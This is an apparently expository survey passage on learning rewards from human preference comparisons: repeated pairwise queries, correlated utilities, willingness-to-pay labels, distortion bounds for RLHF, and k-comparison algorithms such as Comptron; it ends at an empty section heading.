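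To find the item with the highest average utility, a learner must ask the same person the same question more times when the averages are close. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same known β. Let g be the smallest gap between the average utilities of any two items. They prove that the learner needs on the order of log(1/g) answers from the same person about the same pair in the same context, and that this many suffice if it asks enough people. One answer from each person is not enough, however many people it asks.

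The obvious method estimates each person's utility gap by maximum likelihood, within the permitted range, and averages the estimates. This needs on the order of 1/g² repeats. When a person's true gap is the largest permitted, the estimate can be too low but never too high, and averaging over more people doesn't remove this bias.

A better method uses the fact that the log-odds of a win rate p can be written as an infinite sum:

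log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

If an item wins W of d comparisons made by the same person, the learner uses the estimate H(W) − H(d − W), where H(W) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W and H(0) = 0. On average, the estimate exactly equals the first d terms of the sum. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so a logarithmic number of repeats is enough. Dividing by β converts the estimate to units of utility.

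In the opening example with β = 20, A wins 53% of single comparisons. With one answer per person, each estimate is 1 or −1, so the method counts votes and puts A first. With eight answers each, B's supporters almost always choose B all eight times, which gives an estimate of 2.72 in B's favour. A's supporters sometimes choose B, so their average estimate is only 1.81 in A's favour. Weighted by group size, B now leads by 1.087 to 1.085. Seven answers per person would not have been enough. The true log-odds are 20 for B's supporters and 2 for A's, so the estimate for B's supporters is still far too low, and correcting it fully would take an enormous number of repeats. The hidden constant in log(1/g) therefore matters a great deal when β is large.

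Aiyer and Shao also give a method that randomizes the number of repeats. It needs only a constant number on average, but some people still have to answer on the order of log(1/g) times. In the January 2024 dataset of LM Arena, a website where users compare language models, users cast fewer than three votes each on average, and these did not have to be about the same pair.

All these results assume that a person's repeated answers are independent. Someone who remembers their first answer may give it again, which makes a weak preference look like a strong one.

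### Choosing the best of three

Utilities can also be correlated across items, as when people who like one coffee tend to like another. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) model a random person's utilities as a multivariate Gaussian, with an average for each item and a correlation for each pair. This has the same form as Thurstone's general law, which has more unknowns than equations. They prove that with three or more items, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit the same pairwise win rates, even after fixing the utility scale's arbitrary zero and unit.

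A choice among three items can reveal a correlation between utilities that no pairwise comparison can. For example, if two coffees and a tea have the same average utility and the same spread, each wins half its comparisons with each of the others, whatever the correlations. If the three utilities are independent, each drink is the favourite of a third of the people. But if people nearly always like the two coffees equally, the tea is the favourite of about half, and the coffees share the rest. With a correlation of 0.8 between the coffees' utilities, the tea is the favourite of 43%.

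Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that this works in general. The probabilities of choosing each item from each set of three determine all the averages and correlations, up to the choice of zero and unit. Nobody has to answer more than once, and the answers can be anonymous. For n items, on the order of n² triples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, although each has to go to many people. For 100 items, that is about 10,000 of the 161,700 possible triples.

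Knowing the correlations lets a developer predict a person's preferences from their earlier choices. Knowing them doesn't solve the problem in the opening example, because the Gaussian assumption excludes such cases. The difference between two Gaussian utilities is symmetric around its average, so the item that most people prefer also has the higher average utility. The model therefore can't represent a small group with very strong preferences, even with best-of-three data.

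### Voters with linear utilities

A single comparison per person can be enough with the right assumptions. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that utilities are linear in an item's features and each voter has their own list of weights θ whose squares add up to one. The learner asks each voter about one pair, and can choose pairs whose features differ in any direction.

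To see why this works, suppose the learner picks directions at random and, after each answer, records the direction from the rejected item to the chosen one. For each voter, the average of all the directions they would choose is θ times a known factor, which is the same for every voter because every θ has length one. Averaging over voters therefore gives the average weights times that factor, which is enough to identify the item with the highest average utility.

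In the opening example, A could be one unit saltier than B and otherwise identical. The majority has weights of 0.1 on saltiness and 0.995 on thickness, and the minority has weights of −1 and 0. Asking everyone to compare A and B would show a 60% majority for A. Questions about other pairs would also show that the majority cares mostly about thickness. The average weight on saltiness is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34, so B has the higher average utility.

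The result depends on every voter's weights having the same total length, so someone who cares little about any feature counts as much as someone who cares strongly about all of them. The learner must also be able to construct the pairs it needs, as with the made-up hotels.

One comparison per voter still can't show how unequally an item's benefits are spread. If half the voters love salt and half hate it equally, every question splits them 50–50, and the same happens if they disagree about thickness instead. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved that two comparisons per voter are enough to identify the entire distribution of weights. Each voter in the first population would give matching answers to two questions about saltiness, while voters in the second would give unrelated answers if they had no view on salt and chose at random. A single question is also enough if voters can say whether their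 preference is strong. With this information, a developer can choose an item with high average utility that doesn't leave some people much worse off, or pick a small set of items that serves different groups.

### Conflict within one person

A person can also disagree with themselves. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities, each with its own ranking of possible decision rules. Someone asked whether a runaway trolley should spare 1,000 strangers or her mother may feel strongly both that it should save as many people as possible and that it should protect her family. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, she may not care at all. When she is forced to choose, her conflict in the first case and her indifference in the second can both look like picking at random.

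A Bradley–Terry model reduces all the reasons for and against an option to a single difference in scores, so it treats both cases as near ties. Flanigan and Si proved that models of this kind are a special case of theirs, in which indecision is only noise and the way each priority applies to a case doesn't depend on what happens in the others. A wish to avoid harming one group disproportionately fails the second condition, because whether the harm is disproportionate depends on the whole pattern of decisions.

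People who must choose when their priorities conflict may pick at random, always favour one side, or follow the priority they consider most important. In simulations where each priority concerned one known feature, Flanigan and Si found that such behaviour reduced the learner's accuracy greatly on some measures and only modestly on others. Letting the simulated people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed. This was true even when they didn't say whether the cause was conflict or indifference, because in both cases the arguments for one option do not clearly outweigh those for the other.

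## Why comparisons within one case cannot weigh mistakes across cases

A learner can choose badly even when all its comparisons come from one judge with perfectly consistent preferences. Each comparison so far has been between options in a single context, such as two answers to the same prompt. Such comparisons show which option is right in each context, but a learner that can't be right in every context also needs to know where a mistake would do the most harm.

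### Two worlds with the same answers

Suppose a car's camera can't distinguish a half-hidden stop sign from a red postbox, and the car encounters the two equally often. It should brake at the sign and drive on at the postbox, but it has to do the same thing in both contexts. So the only permitted rules are "always brake" and "always drive on", and each is right in one context.

The utility gap is the utility lost by taking the wrong decision instead of the right one. Suppose it is 0.9 at the sign and 0.1 at the postbox. "Always brake" is wrong only at postboxes, so it loses 0.1 half the time, or 0.05 on average. "Always drive on" loses 0.45 on average. But the gaps could be the other way round, for example if the sign stood on an empty private road and the postbox on a busy one where sudden braking causes collisions.

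| Utility gaps | Average loss, always brake | Average loss, always drive on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at the sign, 0.1 at the postbox | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 at the sign, 0.9 at the postbox | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The judge gives the same answers in both worlds: brake at the sign, drive on at the postbox. No number of answers can therefore show which world the learner is in, yet choosing the wrong rule adds 0.40 to the loss. A learner that picks between the two rules with equal probability has an expected loss 0.20 above that of the better rule in either world, and no method can guarantee a smaller gap.

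The problem disappears if the camera can tell the two objects apart. The car can then brake at signs and drive on at postboxes, which is the best rule whatever the gaps are. One error-free comparison in each context is enough to find this rule.

### Excess risk and misspecified rules

Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, study the general problem. Contexts x come from some distribution, a rule f takes the decision f(x), and u(x, y) is the utility of decision y in context x. They assume only that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that they add up across contexts. The expected utility of a rule is U(f) = E[u(x, f(x))], and its excess risk is

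max U(g) − U(f),

where the maximum runs over all permitted rules g. If each context offers two decisions, this equals

E[gap(x) · (1{f is wrong at x} − 1{g* is wrong at x})],

where g* is the best permitted rule and 1{…} is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Comparisons within a context reveal where each rule is wrong, but they don't reveal gap(x).

A class of rules is well specified if it contains a rule that is right in every context, and misspecified otherwise. A slightly misspecified class does little harm. The learner can pick the rule in the class that is wrong in the smallest share of contexts, and because no gap exceeds 1, the excess risk is at most that share. If the share is 2%, the learner loses at most 0.02, but in the car example it is 50%, so the bound is 0.5.

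Bhatia and colleagues also consider a learner that estimates the utilities in a sample of contexts and picks the rule with the highest estimated total. They prove that its excess risk is at most twice the sum of

- the largest difference, for any permitted rule, between its average utility on the sample and its expected utility, and
- the largest error in the estimated utilities, multiplied by the share of sampled contexts in which the chosen rule and the best rule for the sample disagree.

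The first of these is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the learner sees more contexts, provided the class of rules isn't too flexible. The second comes from not knowing the utilities. It is zero if some permitted rule is right in every sampled context, because comparisons are then enough to find that rule. Otherwise the learner needs better estimates of the utilities, which Bhatia and colleagues obtain by asking the judge to compare decisions in several contexts at once.

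### An impossibility theorem for language models

The same problem arises with language models because training can't make every response ideal. The network has limited capacity, and developers usually keep it close to the original model. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) therefore ask in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* which feasible model the developer would prefer overall, so they don't have to average different people's views.

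They assume that preferences between models are complete, transitive and continuous, and that mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is preferred. Under these conditions, the overall value of a model π can be written as

Σ π(y | x) r(x, y),

where the sum runs over all prompts x and responses y, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y. They prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred feasible model from ordinal comparisons between responses to the same prompt, however many it receives.

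The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to one prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the other. Two developers can agree on both of these judgments but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm must pick the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

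Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with a model that corrects a critical medical error, a gain of 100 units, and a second model that improves two other responses by 0.2 units each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although its total gain is only 0.4 units.

They also prove that two reward functions r and r′ represent the same preferences between models only if r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x), where the zero point b(x) can differ between prompts but the unit a > 0 must be the same for all of them. Error-free comparisons between responses to the same prompt would have the same results even if each prompt had its own unit.

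The theorem shows that a bad case exists for every algorithm, but not how often such cases occur in practice. To look for trade-offs in real training, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. This is consistent with a trade-off between prompts, but the model wasn't trained on these examples, so some of the losses may have risen because it generalised poorly.

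### Can the judge's mistakes reveal the gaps?

The theorem assumes error-free answers, but real judges make mistakes, and under the Bradley–Terry model they make more when the utility gap is small. If the log-odds of a correct answer equal the gap, the judge in the car example is right 71% of the time where the gap is 0.9 and 52.5% of the time where it is 0.1. With about 50 answers in each context, we could then identify the larger gap with roughly 97% probability.

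*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) turns this idea into a general guarantee. It assumes the learner knows the curve linking reward differences to win rates, and that the curve's slope is at least α over the whole range of differences. The algorithm repeatedly compares new behaviour with a fixed reference and converts the win rate into an approximate reward. Any reinforcement learning method that tolerates small errors in the rewards can then find a nearly optimal policy. The number of comparisons grows with 1/α², so many are needed if the curve is nearly flat anywhere in the range.

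Wang and colleagues also prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the answers are error-free, or if the curve is unknown, even when it must be one of only two candidates. The car example shows why the curve matters. Suppose the gaps are 0.1 at the sign and 0.9 at the postbox, but the judge is much more attentive at signs. If her log-odds of being right are nine times the gap at signs and one ninth of the gap at postboxes, she is again right 71% of the time at the sign and 52.5% at the postbox. The learner would wrongly conclude that mistakes at the sign are more serious than mistakes at the postbox.

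Whitfill and Slocum give a more realistic example. One pair of responses differs only in an obvious spelling error, and another contrasts accurate health information with dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would give the two improvements about equal weight.

Even a very large number of answers would not show how much worse the medical error is than the spelling error. Suppose annotators avoid the spelling error 99% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 4.6. If avoiding the medical error is worth 1,000 times as much, its score gap should be about 4,600, and an annotator would choose the dangerous advice less than once in 10^1,900 comparisons. Real annotators misclick far more often than that. If they do so once in 1,000 comparisons, the estimated gap is 6.9, only 1.5 times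 the gap for the spelling error, and collecting more answers would just make the estimate of this wrong ratio more precise.

Whitfill and Slocum add that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair of responses, so there is no win rate to calculate. This objection is weaker, because a scoring function can pool comparisons between similar responses. But pooling helps only if annotators' mistakes depend on the utility gap in the same way across prompts, which is the assumption in doubt.

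Even a known curve may not be enough. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) points out that utilities could be the strengths in a Bradley–Terry model instead of the scores. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a win rate of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, and so do utilities of 0.09 and 0.01, although the gap between them is ten times smaller. The win rates determine only the ratios of utilities within each context, so the learner still can't tell which contexts matter most.

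### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask for the gap directly. The annotator chooses the better response and then states her willingness to pay, meaning the most she would spend to get it instead of the worse one. In the car example, she might offer $9 for the right decision at the sign and $1 for the right decision at the postbox. Training then fits the reward to these payments by minimising

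Σ (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − w)²,

where w is the stated payment for getting y⁺ instead of y⁻. If the data cover every prompt and every pair of responses, maximising the average fitted reward always leads to the most preferred feasible model. This theorem assumes that people report their true valuations and that an extra dollar is worth the same to them however much they have already spent.

Money has an advantage over a rating scale because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, while a rating of 5 needn't mean five times the quality of a 1. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead keeps the graded labels that annotators already give. Earlier methods used hand-set weights or margins for each grade, but this one estimates such quantities from the data, so the distances between grades depend on the statistical model.

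To test willingness to pay, Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments on pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and from Chatbot Arena (since renamed LM Arena). Five people did all the labelling, and each training item was judged by only one of them. On a small separate set used to check consistency, the labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time. They reported that stating a payment took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing. Some gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars. To make the answers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's values by the standard deviation of that person's values.

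The values look sensible in the two printed examples. One labeller gave 6.34 for replacing a meaningless error code with a proper answer about data structures. The value was only 0.13 when both responses explained "nuclear family" accurately and one was more formal and informative.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the payments and another on the choices alone, using DPO. On new pairs, the mean squared error in predicting the stated payments was 55.92% lower for the model trained on payments. This shows that the payments contain a learnable pattern that standard training on choices doesn't recover. It doesn't show that the payments measure true utility, since only one of the models was trained to predict payments.

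They also argue against the Bradley–Terry model on the grounds that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of the same pair, but doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from one pair to another.

### Does training on payments give better models?

In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts. Labellers compared the responses to each prompt, stated their payments, and then said which model they preferred overall. The algorithm could choose any mixture of the two models. In 401 trials, the payment-based method gave more weight to the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%, which add up to more than 100% because a tie counted as a success for both. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted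 several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the difference may be somewhat exaggerated.

A second experiment used a reward model in place of human judges. One copy of the language model Mistral-7B learned from the exact difference in reward between two responses, and another learned only from which response had the higher reward. The first copy's average reward was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the second did after more than 14,000. Since the simulated differences contained no errors, cardinal labels probably could not help much more than this in such a setting.

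The third experiment used the real payments. The table compares the two training methods on held-out pairs and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a model's responses beat GPT-4's.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response favoured | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
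| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, rated the importance of each difference and judged whether it concerned substance or style. As the theory predicts, training on payments hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but the model got more of the important pairs right and fewer of the stylistic ones. These differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for them. The benefit also depended heavily on how strongly training kept the model close to the original. With a much weaker constraint, the advantage on the payment-weighted measure grew from 4 to 28 percentage points.

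The labellers stated what they would pay but never had to pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics suggesting that stated and real payments don't differ greatly. If every labeller stated double their true valuations, the best model would stay the same, because only the relative sizes of the gaps matter. Exaggerating some kinds of improvement more than others would do more harm. For example, a labeller who will never have to pay might offer a large sum for a correction to medical advice because that seems the responsible answer. The experiments can't detect this, since most of them use the stated payments or the labellers' own judgments as the standard.

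### How much performance comparisons can lose

Zhao and colleagues calculated how large the loss can be when a language model learns only from comparisons. They assume that a trained model has m strategies, such as answering directly or checking its work along the way, and that further training only changes which strategy it uses for which prompts. There are far more prompts than the model can tell apart, so it can't always pick the best strategy.

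This resembles an election in which the prompts are the voters and the strategies are the candidates, except that one person can make all the judgments. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure the loss by distortion, which is again the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility achieved.

Zhao and colleagues proved that for every pretrained model and every learning algorithm, some set of utilities makes the distortion at least on the order of √m. This holds even with unlimited error-free comparisons, and even if the m strategies' utilities sum to one for each prompt.

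A simple version of the proof has 100 strategies and a model that can't tell any prompts apart. The prompts fall into ten equal groups, each with a different best strategy, and the other strategies are ranked in the same fixed order in every group. Whatever the algorithm does, it must use at least one of the ten best strategies with a probability of no more than 10%. The proof gives that strategy a utility of 1 on the prompts in its group, where every other strategy has a utility of almost 0. On all other prompts, every strategy has a utility of about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

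Always using the neglected favourite yields an average utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The algorithm uses it at most 10% of the time and otherwise gets 0.009, so its average is at most 0.019. The distortion is therefore at least 5.7. The full proof also covers models that can distinguish between some prompts, by showing that one can divide the prompts into groups that remain almost evenly mixed however the model sorts them.

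If the answers are noisy and utilities act as Bradley–Terry strengths, the worst-case distortion is even larger, on the order of m up to logarithmic factors. Noise normally gives the learner more information, but this theorem also drops the requirement that the utilities for each prompt add up to one, so some prompts can matter far more than others.

These are worst cases, but Zhao and colleagues argue that something similar happens when models learn to reason. Suppose that checking an answer makes it slightly more tedious on 90% of problems, which lowers utility by 0.05 each time, and prevents a serious mistake on the other 10%, which raises utility by 1. The checked answer loses nine comparisons out of ten, although checking raises average utility by 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055.

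The language model Gemini 2.0 Pro stood in for annotators in a test of whether they would penalise such checking. It compared pairs of correct solutions, only one of which included a check of its earlier steps. Under standard annotation instructions, it preferred the direct solution on 78% of problems from the MATH dataset and 52% from LiveBench, and the solution with the check on 22% and 41%. Choosing the direct solution is reasonable when both are correct. The experiment therefore illustrates how comparisons could discourage a useful habit, but it doesn't measure how much this would reduce performance.

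### How much cardinal data is enough

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of cardinal data can remove most of the loss. They rely on a theorem from *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019). It concerns elections in which the organiser knows each voter's full ranking and can also ask voters how much some of the candidates are worth to them. The table shows what that paper's methods can guarantee without randomness. Only the first row assumes that each voter's values add up to one.

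| Questions about values, per voter | For m = 100, ignoring constants | Distortion, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | m² |
| One | 1 | m |
| log m | 7 | √m |
| log² m | 44 | constant |

In the method for the last row, each voter first states the value of their favourite candidate. Binary search then finds the last candidate in the voter's ranking worth at least half as much, the last worth at least a quarter as much, and so on. Candidates between two boundaries get the value at the lower one, which is too low by a factor of at most about two. Candidates worth less than 1/m of the favourite matter so little that the method can ignore them, so there are about log m boundaries, and finding each takes about log m questions. The winner is the candidate with the highest estimated total.

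The number of questions is per voter, which means per prompt in Zhao and colleagues' analogy, so the total still grows with the number of prompts. The saving is also small when there are few strategies. With 100 strategies, 44 questions per prompt replace 100, while with a million strategies about 400 questions would be enough. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) records a conjecture that on the order of log m questions per voter would be enough for constant distortion. The theorem is also about electing one winner, whereas a language model can use different strategies for different prompts.

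The answers don't have to be exact. Amanatidis and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold, with worse constants, if every stated value is within a constant factor of the true value. In the car example, a judge could misstate both gaps by any factor below three and the learner would still choose the right rule.

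## Comparing several decisions at once: the k-comparison oracle

One question would have settled the car example: is it better to brake at both the sign and the postbox, or to drive on at both? If braking is better by 0.9 in utility at the sign and driving on is better by 0.1 at the postbox, a judge who never errs will choose braking. This is a k-comparison with k = 2, because it covers two contexts. Bhatia and colleagues proposed such questions for learning how much each mistake matters.

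Two contexts are enough here only because the car meets signs and postboxes equally often. If it meets five postboxes for every sign, "always brake" is the better rule only if the gap at the sign is more than five times the gap at the postbox. The judge then has to weigh one sign against five postboxes, which requires k = 6.

### The question and its answer

A k-comparison names k contexts x₁, …, x_k and two complete sets of decisions for them, y₁, …, y_k and y′₁, …, y′_k. The correct answer is the first set if

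u(x₁, y₁) + … + u(x_k, y_k) ≥ u(x₁, y′₁) + … + u(x_k, y′_k),

and the second set otherwise. The oracle, usually a person, gives the correct answer with probability 1 − η and the opposite answer with probability η, where η is below one half.

The same context may appear several times, as the postbox does in the 6-comparison. If both sets contain the same decision, its utility cancels, so an oracle for k-comparisons can also answer any comparison of fewer decisions. Adding a constant to all the utilities in one context doesn't change the answer, because both sets cover the same contexts. A k-comparison therefore depends only on the sum of the differences in utility within contexts.

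### From one context to whole rules

With k = 1, the oracle is an ordinary pairwise comparison, which can't show whether a mistake in one context is worse than a mistake in another. With k = 2, the judge can say which of two utility gaps is larger, and with larger k, she can say roughly how many times larger it is.

If k has no limit, the learner can ask about whole decision rules. It repeats each context in proportion to how often it occurs, then puts one rule's decisions on one side of the comparison and another rule's on the other. The 6-comparison with one sign and five postboxes does this exactly for "always brake" and "always drive on". Whitfill and Slocum proved that comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't identify the best language model. Their theorem doesn't apply to unlimited k-comparisons, because the learner can use them to ask which of two models is better overall.

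With unlimited k, questions can also represent comparisons between lotteries. Suppose a question repeats one context ten times. One side takes decision A seven times and decision B three times, and the other side takes decision C all ten times. Because utilities add up, the judge should prefer the first side exactly when a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B is better than getting C for certain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used preferences between lotteries to define cardinal utility, so it makes sense that questions of this form can recover it.

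### Why the sampled contexts are enough

Bhatia and colleagues prove that a learner can find a good rule to apply to new contexts without knowing the utilities there. This holds even though they allow the utility to be any function between 0 and 1, so that knowing it perfectly in 10,000 contexts reveals nothing about its values in the next one.

The proof compares three quantities for each rule f: its expected utility U(f), its average true utility on the sample, U_S(f), and its average estimated utility on the sample. Let f̂ be the permitted rule with the highest estimated average, and g* the permitted rule with the highest expected utility. The excess risk of f̂ is

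U(g*) − U(f̂) = [U(g*) − U_S(g*)] + [U_S(g*) − U_S(f̂)] + [U_S(f̂) − U(f̂)].

The outer brackets contain only sampling error. Neither can exceed D, the largest difference between any permitted rule's average utility in the sample and its expected utility. With 1,000 permitted rules and 10,000 sampled contexts, D is below 0.023 with 95% probability, by a standard inequality. The two brackets then add at most 0.046 to the excess risk, however irregular the utility function is.

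The middle bracket comes from errors in the estimated utilities. It is at most U_S(f_S) − U_S(f̂), where f_S is the rule that is truly best on the sample. Contexts where f_S and f̂ take the same decision contribute nothing to this difference. In the others, the estimate for each of the two decisions can be off by at most some amount E, so f̂ can look as good as f_S while being worse by up to 2E. Adding up the three brackets gives the bound on the excess risk stated earlier:

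2D + 2E · (share of sampled contexts where f_S and f̂ disagree).

This learner can keep a list of estimated utilities for its sample and discard the list once it has chosen a rule, whereas a reward model has to predict the scores of responses that no one has judged.

### Comptron

Comptron, the algorithm that Bhatia and colleagues designed, estimates each utility gap as a fraction of the largest gap in the sample, since only the relative sizes matter. With two possible decisions per context and a judge who never errs, it works as follows:

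1. Ask one ordinary comparison in each context to find the right decision.
2. Use 2-comparisons to find the context with the largest gap, by comparing each context with the largest found so far.
3. For every other context, find its gap by binary search, weighing k/2 copies of it against a varying number of copies of the largest-gap context.
4. Choose the permitted rule whose mistakes have the smallest total estimated gap.

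To compare how much mistakes matter in two contexts, the learner gives the judge two sets of decisions to choose between. One set is right in every copy of the first context and wrong in every copy of the second, and the other set is the reverse. The judge's choice shows which group of mistakes would be worse.

Suppose the stop sign has the largest gap, and the gap at a speed bump is 0.30 times as large. With k = 8, the learner always uses four copies of the speed bump. Its estimate of this fraction starts at 1, the highest possible value.

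| Copies weighed | Total gaps, in units of the sign's gap | Conclusion | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 speed bumps against 2 signs | 1.2 against 2 | below 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 speed bumps against 1 sign | 1.2 against 1 | at least 0.25 | 0.5 |

The true fraction lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and Comptron returns the upper end. The error is 0.20, within the guaranteed bound of 2/k = 0.25. Returning the middle of the interval would halve this bound, but the bound would still shrink in proportion to 1/k.

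Each search halves the interval until its width is 2/k, which takes log₂(k/2) questions. For n contexts, the total is

n + (n − 1) + (n − 1) log₂(k/2),

which is on the order of n log k. With 1,000 contexts, this is 3,997 questions for k = 8 and 6,994 for k = 64. Going from 8 to 64 makes the guaranteed error eight times smaller and takes only 75% more questions, although each question can be much longer.

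The error in the estimated gaps is on the order of 1/k, and so is its contribution to the excess risk. The rest of the excess risk is sampling error, which doesn't depend on k.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A wrong answer early in a binary search can ruin the estimate. If the judge wrongly says that four speed bumps are worse than two signs, the search permanently rules out every value below 0.5. Rob-Comptron, the version for judges who err, multiplies the number of questions by 1/(1 − 2η)² and some logarithmic factors. Repeating a question until the answer is reliable usually requires an increase of this size.

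For example, the learner could repeat each of the 3,997 questions until one answer leads by a set number. To keep the chance of any mistake below 1%, it needs a lead of 6 if η is 10%, which takes about 30,000 questions in total. If η is 40%, it needs a lead of 32 and about 640,000 questions. As before, these numbers apply when repeated answers are independent.

Mistakes on near ties add little error to the estimate. Suppose the speed bump's true fraction is 0.49 and the judge wrongly puts it above 0.5. The next question compares four speed bumps with three signs, and the correct answer leads to an estimate of 0.75. The error is 0.26, only slightly more than the guaranteed maximum of 0.25.

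### Why no learner can beat 1/k

Bhatia and colleagues also proved that no other method using k-comparisons can beat the 1/k rate in the worst case. A problem with two contexts shows why. Context R is rare and has a gap of 1. Context C is common, and its gap is either almost 0 or exactly 1/k. One permitted rule is right only at R, and the other is right only at C.

No k-comparison can reveal which gap C has. If the two sides make different numbers of mistakes at R, at most k − 1 places remain for C. Even with the larger gap, the mistakes at C add up to at most (k − 1)/k, which is less than 1, so the side with fewer mistakes at R wins with either gap. If the two sides make the same number of mistakes at R, the side with fewer mistakes at C wins, again with either gap.

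Now let R occur with probability 1/(2k + 1). For k = 8, this is 1/17, so the average losses are as follows:

| Gap at C | Loss of the rule right only at R | Loss of the rule right only at C |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | almost 0 | 1/17 |
| 1/8 | 2/17 | 1/17 |

The wrong choice has an excess risk of 1/17 in either case, and the learner can't tell from the answers which choice is wrong. Picking at random gives an expected excess risk of 1/34, or about 0.03, and no method can guarantee less in both cases. For general k, the same calculation gives 1/(4k + 2). More contexts or more questions can't lower this limit, but questions that compare more decisions at once can. For example, a 10-comparison could compare nine copies of C with one of R, and nine mistakes with a gap of 1/8 are worse than one with a gap of 1.

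### Asking every possible question

The worst case has a large gap and a tiny one, with nothing in between. Most samples will contain intermediate gaps, and a learner can measure smaller gaps against them. Suppose the gaps are 1 at a stop sign, 0.22 at a speed bump and 0.05 at a puddle. With k = 8, Comptron compares four puddles with stop signs and learns only that the puddle's gap is below 0.25, so it returns 0.25.

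Other 8-comparisons give a much better answer. Four speed bumps matter less than one sign and five matter more, so the speed bump's gap is between 0.20 and 0.25. Similarly, four puddles matter less than one speed bump and five matter more, so the puddle's gap is between a fifth and a quarter of the speed bump's, which puts it between 0.04 and 0.0625.

Bhatia and colleagues extend this idea with a second estimator, which uses the answers to every possible k-comparison about the sampled contexts and keeps all the utility functions consistent with them. For each permitted rule, it then calculates the largest loss relative to the best permitted rule under any of these utility functions, and it chooses the rule with the smallest such loss. No further k-comparison on the sample could distinguish between the remaining utility functions, so the estimator is optimal for the particular problem, up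 to constants, as well as in the worst case.

However, the estimator needs on the order of nᵏ questions. For 1,000 contexts and k = 8, this is 10²⁴, compared with about 4,000 for Comptron. The estimator is useful as a standard for judging other methods, but nobody could run it on a sample of this size. An algorithm that used intermediate gaps as weights, as in the puddle example, could gain part of the advantage with far fewer questions.

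### Do utilities add up?

All these guarantees assume that the value of a set of decisions is the sum of their separate utilities. Flanigan and Si show that this assumption fails for the wish to avoid harming one group disproportionately and for other ideas of fairness. An egalitarian judges a rule by how much the worst-off person receives in the long run. Equal treatment requires a rule to treat people alike if they differ only in membership of a protected group. Neither standard can be split into a separate score for each case.

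In Flanigan and Si's simplest example, there are two goods and two people, a and b, who would benefit equally from either good. An egalitarian wants each person to get one. If we ask her only who should get the first good, her answer depends on who gets the second. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, the reasons for a and b cancel. Flanigan and Si prove that no learner can detect such a priority from comparisons within one case, even if it knows that the priority might exist. If she also thinks that a deserves each good slightly more, the learner will conclude that a should get both.

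2-comparisons can at least reveal the problem. She would rather give the first good to a and the second to b than give both to a. If utilities were additive, this would mean that the second good is better given to b. But she would also rather give the first good to b and the second to a than give both to b, which would mean the opposite, so no additive utilities fit both answers. Comptron never uses such a pair of comparisons, so it would not detect the contradiction, but a developer could include a few as a test.

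Additivity can also fail when a question repeats the same mistake. Suppose a judge feels that m identical mistakes are only √m times as bad as one, so that four are twice as bad. She will then choose to avoid k/2 speed bump mistakes over m sign mistakes only if the speed bump's fraction exceeds √(m/(k/2)). As k grows, the estimate approaches the square of the true fraction. A gap half as large as the sign's would appear only a quarter as large, and neither larger questions nor more repetitions would correct the error.

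### Are larger questions harder to answer?

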